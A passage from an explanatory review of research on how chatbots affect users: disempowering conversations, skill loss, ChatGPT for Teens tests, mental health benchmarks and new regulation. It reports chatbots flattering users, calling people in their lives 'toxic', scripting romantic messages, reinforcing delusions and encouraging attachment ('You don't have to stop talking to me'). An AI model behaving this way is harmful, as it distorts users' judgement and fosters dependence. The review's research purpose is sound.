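Severe cases are rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The overall rates also depend heavily on what people use a chatbot for. Software development made up about 40% of the sample, and less than 1% of those conversations had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot used less for programming and more for personal advice would probably have higher overall rates, even if it answered each question exactly as Claude did.

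Claude seldom invented facts in the conversations with reality distortion potential. More often it agreed too readily with what users already believed, or claimed certainty about things it couldn't know, such as what a third person was thinking. In the value judgement category, it labelled people in users' lives "toxic" or "narcissistic". In the action category, it wrote complete messages for users to send to romantic interests, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users had usually asked for all this and rarely objected to it.

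### Regret, ratings and the trend

Some users returned to the conversation and said what they had done. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. In 0.018%, or about 270, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Several regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

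Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a lower bound, since most people who regret a message will not go back and tell the chatbot. But mistakes by the model could also have inflated the figures. The model checked for these signs only in conversations with moderate or severe potential, of which about 13,000 concerned actions. If it wrongly flagged regret in 2% of those, it would have added about 260 false cases.

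Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average when a conversation had moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. That makes sense, because users who regret sending a message have a reason to rate the conversation badly, but if they have come to believe in a conspiracy, they are grateful to the chatbot for revealing it.

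OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests why this matters, since the company had added a reward based on the same kind of rating. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, also called a reward model, which scores replies during training. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the replies that the preference model scored highest. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model favoured such replies less than users' ratings would suggest, but training a chatbot to score well on it would not have removed them either.

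Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with the sharpest rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase continued for months, so Sharma and colleagues doubt that the new models alone explain it. People may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles with a chatbot.

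The rise could also come from a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have high potential and 500 are complaints about broken code. If a better model halves the complaints, the 50 become 6.7% of the total instead of 5%, although nothing about them has changed. Sharma and colleagues found the same rise within the riskiest subjects, such as relationships, which rules out a simple shift from code to personal matters. But people who ask about relationships may also complain less about errors than they used to, which could still explain part of the rise.

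### What happens after the conversation

Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone from one to the next. If a man sends his brother a message that Claude wrote, the brothers might make up, or the man might realise two years later that he had agreed to something he never wanted. He has no reason to reopen the chat in either case. The logs also can't show whether a woman who left her partner on Claude's advice would have left anyway, or whether she was right to leave.

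Distorted values are the hardest to detect afterwards. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases in the December sample, but someone whose values had shifted might judge the change by her new values and approve of it. Researchers could help detect such shifts by interviewing people about what matters to them, first before they start using a chatbot for advice and again a year later.

A bad outcome also doesn't show that someone has lost an ability. The person who let a chatbot write her comment about the forest could still write her own next time. To find out whether people's ability has declined, researchers have to take the assistant away and see what they can do.

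### Programmers who learned less

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half could use web search and written instructions. The other half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution to both tasks if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

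The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of a possible 27. That is about 15% of the available marks, although Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, and Anthropic's summary reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores followed a bell curve, the average programmer without AI would have beaten about three-quarters of those with it.

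The AI group saved little time in return, averaging about 23 minutes against 25 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin think people learned from their mistakes. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out their causes, compared with one error for the typical programmer with AI. The largest gap in the quiz was on questions about finding faults in code, which fits this explanation. But they did not vary the number of errors independently, so the control group may have learned more for other reasons, such as spending more time writing code.

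The conditions may have made the loss look larger than it would be at work. Participants received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could, so they had little reason to learn Trio. A programmer who knew she would need it every day might read the assistant's code more carefully. Participants took the quiz immediately after the task, so it didn't measure how much either group remembered a month later. The experiment also had no third group that got help from a colleague, so it can't show whether AI is worse for learning than a person who gives away the answer.

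Such research is becoming hard to do. In an earlier pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers had to switch recruitment services and check screen recordings to make sure that the groups differed.

### Doctors before and after AI

The programmers failed to gain a new skill. The loss of an existing skill is harder to demonstrate, and the main evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. It is not a chatbot, but doctors might come to rely on its marks and search less carefully.

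In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to assist with colonoscopies. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. If AI caused the whole fall, doctors working without it missed adenomas in about one more patient in every 17.

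Because the study was observational, AI may not have been the cause. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or something else may have changed at the clinics. Adjusting for known differences did not remove the association, but researchers can adjust only for what they have measured.

A later Norwegian study found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

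| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. They had expected both groups to improve and keep the improvement.

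The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (margin of error 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure for adenomas was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The margins overlap, so both results are compatible with a modest loss of skill. The Norwegian result makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, at least for those doctors.

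Pedersen and colleagues call their study a trial, but they did not randomise anyone either. The less experienced doctors may have gained skill through practice over those years, which could have hidden a loss caused by AI. Three of the seven also performed no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. A stronger study would give AI to a random half of doctors for several months, then compare how both halves perform without it.

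### Whether people give up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether brief use of AI affects effort as well as skill. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. One group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the other worked alone. The assistant already had the solutions to the fraction problems, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three final problems.

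| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: others | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass that test without understanding fractions. In total, exclusions removed only six of the 191 people in the AI group but 43 of the 163 in the other group, so the experiment compared people of mixed ability with a group that had lost many of its weakest members.

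In the second experiment, the researchers measured everyone's ability before offering AI and excluded some people based on the results. The gap in solved problems fell from 17 percentage points to six, which is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in skipping could well have been. The reading experiment found clear differences in both measures, but it was the smallest of the three. The evidence that AI reduced unaided performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made people give up.

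Participants' pay also didn't depend on their answers, so they lost nothing by skipping problems, and some may have skipped because they were annoyed at losing the assistant without explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, or that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. Both ideas are reasonable, but the experiments didn't test them. The experiments also don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

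Liu and colleagues cite two studies that followed students for longer. Bastani and colleagues found that school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and Barcaui found a lasting loss among university students after coursework with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that experiments repeatedly find that AI improves people's work while they have it, but leaves their later unaided performance either unchanged or worse. The result depends heavily on how the assistant behaves.

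That paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning across society. Companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. This gap may be one reason Chalkidis and Søgaard found no papers on deskilling at the leading AI conferences, though *Who's in Charge?* appeared as a poster at one of them, ICML, in 2026.

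"Your Brain on ChatGPT", a 2025 preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, is the best-known study of AI and thinking, but also among the weakest. It concerns people who wrote essays with an AI assistant, and its subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt". Liu and colleagues list it among the studies limited by small samples, in which a few unusual participants can create or hide a difference. Low effort is also weak evidence of cognitive debt, because people with help presumably do less work while they have it. To show that their thinking is worse afterwards, researchers have to test them without help, preferably after weeks rather than minutes.

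### The argument from earlier tools

People have always handed work to tools, and have often been better off for it. Few sailors can now find their position from the stars, because satellite navigation does it for them. Sharma and colleagues use this example to argue that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. The sailor still knows where he is and can go where he wants. Similarly, an accountant who uses software instead of adding up columns by hand has more time to think about tax.

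The experiments don't refute this argument. Psychologists already knew that people who rely on notes or search engines can do worse when these are taken away. Liu and colleagues didn't test a group with calculators, which might also have done worse on fractions after losing them. They reply that fractions are a foundation for algebra, so a child who never masters them can't move on to harder work. That is a good reason to be careful with children, but their participants were adults recruited online, many of whom may never need algebra again.

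A chatbot can take over more of a task than a calculator can. To use a calculator, a shopkeeper has to know to multiply the price by the number of boxes. She can give a chatbot the whole order and never think about which calculation to do. It can also write to her supplier and advise her whether to accept his apology. Someone who hands over one skill can spend the time on another, but this works less well if the same assistant takes over the second skill too.

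### When a lost skill matters

A skill obviously matters when the tool fails. How much it matters depends on how often that happens and what the tool offers the rest of the time. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of patients before using AI. With AI she finds them in 34%, but her own skill declines, and on days without it she finds them in only 22%. If AI is available for a share p of her patients, her average is

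34p + 22(1 − p)

This equals 28 when p is 0.5, so her patients as a whole gain if the AI works more than half the time, though those who come on days when it doesn't are worse off. But if AI doesn't improve her results, as it didn't detectably improve those of the experienced Norwegian doctors, her patients gain nothing to offset any loss of skill.

People may also need the skill they hand over in order to check the tool. A sailor doesn't need to navigate by the stars to see that his satellite receiver is wrong when it puts him in the middle of a field. But a programmer who can't find faults in code has no similarly easy way to check code written by AI, and many patients can't recognise a wrong medical answer. Shen and Tamkin see this as a safety problem. If people increasingly supervise AI systems that write software, those who learned programming with such systems may lack the skill to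 supervise them. Another AI could check the code, but someone would still have to judge whether to believe its findings.

The gap in the Trio quiz was largest for this skill. This is only weak evidence about supervision, because nobody in the experiment had to review dangerous software. A better test would give both groups AI-written code with a serious hidden fault and count how many people in each group approved it.

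It also matters whether the person chose to give up the skill. A man who decides never to learn to read a map can understand what he is giving up. A junior programmer with an impatient manager may have no such choice, and a schoolchild can't yet know which skills she will want. Some participants with AI in the Trio experiment said afterwards that they had been "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention. They had also rated their own learning lower than participants without AI did, so they were partly aware of the loss, but only after the task, when it was too late to go back.

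Relying on an assistant may also harm people other than the user. If a doctor gets worse at spotting polyps, her patients are the ones whose polyps go undetected, and nobody asked them whether they accepted that risk.

Judgement about one's own life is harder to compare with navigation, because no instrument can measure how much a woman values her marriage the way a satellite can locate a sailor. Sharma and colleagues think that losing a skill disempowers people when they need it to see their situation accurately, to sense what matters to them, or to act on what matters. They accept some deference, such as that of children to their parents or of adults who prefer to follow an authority.

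By that standard, writing a message to a partner could be an important skill. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked for the exact words at every step of a romance, sometimes over 100 or more exchanges. Without this help, some of them might have said nothing and missed out on a relationship, while others might have learned to speak for themselves. Researchers could test whether scripts hinder that learning by randomly offering people either complete scripts or questions about what they want to say, and later asking everyone to write a difficult message alone.

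### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Not everyone who had AI in the Trio experiment did badly. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings and sorted 24 participants by how they had used the AI.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
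| Relied on it to find and check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked for explanations or concepts scored about as well as the average programmer without AI, or better. Those who asked only about concepts were nearly as quick as those who let the assistant write everything. The highest score is the least reliable because only two people achieved it. Some participants typed out the assistant's code by hand, which brought no noticeable benefit over pasting it.

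These people chose how to use the assistant, so the differences may reflect who they were. A curious programmer may both ask more questions and learn more whatever she does. The second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues had larger groups. People who said they had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who never had AI and 65% for people who said they had mainly asked for answers. The groups had similar scores before they got the assistant, so ability is a less likely explanation, but the hint users may still have been more motivated.

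Bastani and colleagues provide the best evidence that design matters. They also tested a version of GPT-4 set up as a tutor to guide pupils through the work, and according to Liu and colleagues, it partly reduced the harm to later performance. Companies already offer similar settings, such as ChatGPT's study mode. Chalkidis and Søgaard want developers to go further and build chatbots that exercise users' memory, attention and critical thinking while helping them with a task.

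Liu and colleagues doubt that an optional tutor will solve the problem, because the temptation to ask for the answer remains. In their second experiment, 61% of people with the assistant said they mainly used it to get answers, and only 27% said they mainly asked for hints. These participants had nothing to gain from learning fractions, so students with an exam ahead might choose differently. But a tired student can still switch off study mode or open another chatbot that will write the essay.

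## ChatGPT for Teens and the tests of psychological safeguards

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, it gave parents some control over study mode. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT is meant to guide a pupil through the work instead of doing it. Raj, in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, writes that a pupil can get round this by choosing "Show me the answer" or by deleting the prefix "@study" from a message.

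The product's other safeguards, which concern distress and attachment, are harder to test. Checking whether ChatGPT has done a pupil's homework takes less than a minute, but finding out whether a reply comforted a lonely teenager or made her lonelier takes much longer. Developers and outside researchers therefore mostly score the chatbot's replies and assume that better replies lead to better outcomes.

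### How the teen mode works

ChatGPT for Teens is a mode of the ordinary app. It switches on when the account information gives an age under 18 or OpenAI's system estimates that the user is under 18, according to The Indian Express. The mode limits conversations on sensitive subjects, sometimes suggests a break and is supposed to behave less like a friend.

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert after a dangerous conversation. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that employees review all flagged content first and the company aims to notify parents within an hour. The review makes sense because a detector for rare crises raises many false alarms. Teenagers whose parents haven't linked an account still get ChatGPT for Teens, but nobody receives alerts about them.

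### Common Sense Media's assessment

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, published an assessment of the new mode in October 2026. Testers at its Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, some in the five weeks before the launch and the rest from 25 August. The earlier tests used paid accounts, according to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Some accounts belonged to supposed 13-year-olds with a linked parent and others to supposed 17-year-olds without one.

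The institute wrote 390 prompts about mental health, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. The table shows what ChatGPT's replies to those 201 included.

| The reply named | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any medical resource | 77% | 74% |

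If each prompt got one reply before the launch and one after, the number of replies with a hotline fell from about 66 to 46. Chance alone would seldom produce a drop that large, but it could easily produce the fall in the last row, from about 155 replies to 149. Teenagers were about as likely as before to get some kind of referral, but the referral was less likely to be specific.

The teen mode may not have caused the change, since OpenAI could have altered the underlying model in the same weeks. To separate the two effects, testers would have needed some accounts that stayed on the old version into September. But a parent choosing a chatbot needs to know how it behaves now. After the launch, ChatGPT still gave no referral in about a quarter of the cases where psychiatrists wanted one. The institute had set a pass mark of 95% for recognising crises, which ChatGPT missed in three of five categories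 of severe harm: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating.

Some replies were good. When a test account described nearly fainting and a fluttering heartbeat after purging, ChatGPT recognised the physical danger and advised telling a parent and seeing a paediatrician, according to Engadget. It also refused explicit sexual role play. The Youth AI Safety Institute nevertheless rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* and asks OpenAI to pause marketing it.

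The limits on attachment worked unevenly. ChatGPT still expressed feelings and moods, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*. When one supposed teenager wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts. That number is hard to judge, because the testers would have seen few reminders if they mostly held short conversations.

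Age estimation failed in repeated tests. Accounts registered to adults stayed in adult mode even after the tester said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged this. A 13-year-old who enters a false birth date may therefore get none of the protections.

### The dispute over parental alerts

The institute also linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts. Testers then wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. The wider tests ran for several weeks and produced four alerts, some hours or days after the first serious message.

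OpenAI replied that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, which means much of the testing may have ended too early. It also mentioned a possible technical fault, according to Engadget. The institute answered that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. It had also confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*.

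The alerts that did arrive are consistent with both sides' explanations. They came from older accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. The system may send alerts only after a long history of such conversations, which would be a serious fault, or those accounts may have been linked long enough for alerts to work. The institute could find out which by linking a new account, waiting a day, and then starting a first conversation about self-harm.

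OpenAI's objection about the delay, even if correct, applies only to the alerts. The referrals were missing from ChatGPT's own replies, which don't depend on any link to a parent. The delay is itself a weakness, because a parent who links the accounts after a frightening evening will probably assume that the alerts work that night.

Common Sense Media says it runs its evaluations independently, but its institute takes money from the OpenAI Foundation and from companies whose products it tests. Such funding would be more likely to make an evaluator too lenient than too strict, so it is a poor reason to dismiss a harsh evaluation.

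### OpenAI's own figures on teenagers

OpenAI published its first report on teenage use on the same day as the assessment. The Indian Express reports that teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours in a row. Two percent of every million teenage users would be 20,000 people. The average gives little information about the teenagers most at risk, who are probably among the heaviest users.

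OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. This sounds like success, but every conversation ends eventually, and a long one may be near its end when the reminder appears. Suppose that conversations which have lasted long enough to trigger a reminder would go on for another eight minutes on average, and are equally likely to stop at any moment. The share that would end within five minutes anyway is

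1 − e^(−5/8) = 46%

In that case, we would expect "nearly half" even if the reminder had no effect. If the conversations would otherwise have gone on for another 40 minutes on average, only about 12% would have ended in time without the reminder, so it would account for most of the endings. OpenAI's figure is consistent with both cases.

To test whether the reminder affects how long teenagers use ChatGPT, OpenAI might withhold it from a random tenth of eligible conversations and show it in the rest. It should then compare the teenagers' total use over the whole day, because someone who closes one chat may open another ten minutes later.

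The report also said that users with the teen version sent more messages about education. OpenAI launched the mode in August, shortly before many schools return, so a rise in homework questions may be due as much to the new school year as to the product.

### From an expert's rubric to a score

Tests of how chatbots handle distress usually need a user's messages, a chatbot's reply and a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good or bad reply. Clinicians help write the rubric, but they can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so a second language model, called the judge, decides which criteria each reply meets.

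OpenAI released one such test, MentalHealthBench, on 23 September 2026. The company says in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) that earlier evaluations focused mainly on emergencies and left a gap in knowledge about the full range of conversations. The test has 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 53.5% are not acute, 18.2% are severe and 28.3% are emergencies, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. More than 80 licensed psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries took part. For each conversation, two of them independently wrote criteria and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance.

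An invented item shows how this works. A man writes that he has slept three hours a night since his divorce, and asks for help with an excuse to miss his sister's birthday. The specialists might agree on these criteria:

| The reply | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks how he is coping and whether he feels safe | +8 |
| Suggests seeing a doctor about his sleep | +5 |
| Acknowledges how hard the divorce has been | +4 |
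| Helps with the message he asked for | +3 |
| Tells him to call an ambulance | −6 |
| Encourages him to avoid his family | −7 |

A perfect reply earns 20 points. A reply that sympathises, recommends a doctor and writes the excuse, but asks him no questions, earns 12. HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier test of medical conversations, divides the points earned by the highest possible total, which would give this reply 60%. If the reply also told him to call an ambulance, it would get 6 points, or 30%.

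OpenAI generated four replies per model and had its own GPT-5.6 Sol grade them against the criteria. If an item's score is the average of its replies' scores, then scores of 60%, 60%, 30% and 100% in the example would give 62.5%. A single grading mistake could raise the first reply's score from 60% to 100%, for example if GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a casual "hope you're OK" as asking how the man is coping.

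The main finding was that models have improved but still have trouble asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation is. In the invented item, a chatbot that doesn't ask for context can't tell whether the man is merely tired. Diario TI points out that the same company designed the test, chose the judge and published the results. The rubrics give the test a clinical basis, but someone outside the company should repeat the scoring with another judge.

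OpenAI also consulted 44 adults from 16 countries who had used AI for emotional support, but only about non-acute conversations. Although specialists know more about warning signs, users know which replies would have made them close the app, and a test designed without their input could reward correct advice that drives people away.

An average score can also hide how unevenly a test covers different conditions. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), published in *BMJ Mental Health*, identified 332 conversations about mental health in HealthBench. Postpartum depression accounted for 26.8% of them and psychosis for 0.9%, or about 89 conversations and three. A model could fail all three psychosis conversations and hardly lower its average. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) counted 610 mental health conversations in the same benchmark, so the total depends on who decides what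 qualifies as mental health. It also compared 20 models and found that the differences among the leading ones were small enough to be due to chance.

### OpenAI's results and later outside tests

In October 2025, OpenAI began publishing scores for emotional reliance and mental health alongside its jailbreak tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an update released on 3 October. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and it reports that the updated model gave 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards.

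How many replies still fall short after a 65% to 80% reduction depends on how many did before. If it was 10%, between 2% and 3.5% still would. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* also reports that the new model followed the company's standards in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, according to an automated judge. Human experts who compared it with GPT-4o on 677 replies found 39% fewer undesirable ones. The 39% figure doesn't refute the larger reductions, because they come from different conversations and different comparisons. All of these figures measure agreement with standards that OpenAI set.

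Transluce, the laboratory whose results on GPT-5.6 Sol featured in the debate about flattery, has since published a much broader comparison, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model versions that OpenAI and its competitors released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce reports that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide.

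This strongly supports OpenAI's claim that models have improved, because an outsider found a similar trend across several companies. Transluce signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to get special access, but it published a template of the agreements along with the transcripts. It could test the oldest models only through the services that developers use, so app users may have seen somewhat different replies. For models that it could test both ways, the apps were not generally safer, apart from their banners showing crisis resources.

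Recent models still mishandle less obvious requests. For example, they will help with a story about suicide even when details suggest that the user is writing about themselves. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tests by the company mpathic, for which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. The six models generally handled explicit talk of suicide better than vague hints. Signs of an eating disorder may look like enthusiasm for fitness or dieting, which is one reason to test for them separately.

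Conversation length may explain some of the disagreement between tests. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 models in simulated therapy. All of them averaged below 4 out of 6, and they got worse as conversations went on. *K-Bench* (2026) found that current models can do remarkably well in high-risk conversations of up to 20 turns, where the danger emerges gradually. But *K-Bench* tested newer models, and it measured how they respond to a crisis, which a model can do well while still being a mediocre therapist.

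Even a 20-turn conversation is short. Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, counting both sides, so safeguards that weaken only after the fiftieth message would pass all of these tests.

A test that covers more of everyday life gave less favourable results. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues scored ten models on 809 measures, from privacy to learning. The models behaved in desirable ways in 68.7% of evaluations, but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. On learning, they avoided it in 16.3%, though a model loses points for doing a pupil's homework even when the pupil asked it to. Emotional support was among the models' strengths, possibly because companies improved most where public pressure was greatest.

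### Risky behaviour is not the same as harm

All of these tests score the chatbot's behaviour, and none measures what happened to a person afterwards. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft base their method on this distinction in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026). They look for eight chatbot behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm. In four, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, a human past, a body or emotions. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree whatever happens, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

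The detector first uses a statistical classifier that needs little compute to pick out suspicious replies, and a language model then checks them. On replies that a human had labelled, 86% of the detector's flags were correct on average, and it found 76% of the cases. It did worst on claims of emotion, perhaps because phrases like "I'm sad to hear that" are usually just polite.

The detector flagged at least one behaviour in 14.9% of replies from the chat logs of people who had suffered delusions. For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the paper reports 1.5% for the two-stage detector and 0.4% for the language model alone. It has probably swapped these two figures, because the two-stage detector should flag only replies that the language model also flags. With either figure, risky behaviour was at least about ten times as common in the harmful cases. That doesn't show that the behaviour caused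 the harm, because people in distress may ask a chatbot whether it loves them and so prompt the replies that the detector flags.

The team also found that risky behaviour clusters. After a reply that encouraged attachment, the next was 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to do the same. This could mean that conversations escalate, but a similar figure could arise without escalation. If all the flagged replies came from one-seventh of the conversations and were spread evenly within them, the reply after a flagged one would be seven times as likely as average to be flagged.

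Role play also makes flagged replies harder to interpret. In conversations with the companion app Replika, the language model alone flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming to have a body. Most of those contained stage directions, such as a character walking across a room. A user who enjoys a story knows that these actions are fictional, but someone who is losing touch with reality may not, and the reply looks the same in both cases. Akpinar and colleagues therefore warn against treating a flag as evidence that a particular user has come to harm, and say that researchers still have to link such patterns to what happens to people over time.

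### Whether better scores mean better outcomes

None of the tests described here has shown that people who use a higher-scoring model fare better. *K-Bench* comes closer than most because it compared its simulated patients with real conversations between people and AI. That comparison supports the realism of the simulation, but it doesn't show that real patients recover faster, or call a friend more often, after talking to a high-scoring model.

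The link may not be automatic. In the Oxford experiment on medical advice, the results of simulated patients did not predict those of real ones. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots claimed feelings and life experiences, two behaviours that the Microsoft team counts as risky, but they increased attachment without worsening emotional health. A score might therefore predict attachment but not wellbeing, or predict harm only in a few vulnerable users.

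Some behaviours need no such evidence. Nobody should run a trial to find out whether it matters if a chatbot gives a suicidal teenager a method of suicide. Many other behaviours are less clear, such as how often a chatbot should mention a hotline, or whether it may write that it enjoyed a conversation.

A trial could test the middle ground, but only a large one would do. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each of two groups as

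n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the share of people with the outcome and d is the difference to detect. About 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning in a given week. To detect a fall of one-tenth, from 0.15% to 0.135%, each group would need about 1.1 million people. That is hopeless for a university, but the two groups together would be only about 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and OpenAI already compares model versions on random groups.

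The company would also have to ask some users how they are. If a new model made suicidal teenagers stop mentioning suicide, their messages would show fewer signs of risk, and the company could wrongly conclude that they had recovered.

### What California and China require

Lawmakers have not waited for such trials. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that respond like a human and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. It leaves out those that only provide customer service. The law places several duties on companies that run companion chatbots:

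- They must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human.
- They must have a published procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service.
- When they know that a user is a minor, they must by default give a reminder at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. It must suggest a break and repeat that the chatbot is not human.
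- They must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material for minors.
- From July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including on how often they referred users to crisis services.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The yearly reports could be useful, but a count of referrals has the same limits as other scores. A company can raise the count by showing the hotline more often, whether or not anyone calls.

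China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services grew out of a draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. It required companies to suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use and to remind users that they are talking to an AI, particularly when they show signs of dependence. Companies also had to watch for extreme emotions, have a human take over when a user spoke of suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering minors emotional companionship. Details such as the two-hour limit may have changed in the final text.

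The two approaches differ most in how much the company has to know about the user. To send California's reminder to minors, a company needs little more than the user's age and the time elapsed. The Chinese draft called for companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, which might direct help to those who need it but requires close monitoring of private conversations.

Reminders based on session length can miss dependent users. OpenAI says that fewer than 2% of teenage users spend more than three hours in a row on ChatGPT. If Californian teenagers are typical, more than 98% of them would never use it long enough to get the reminder that state law requires. A girl who talks to a chatbot for 40 minutes every night would see no reminders, though she might be more dependent than a boy who once spent a Sunday playing a role-playing game with one.

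### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

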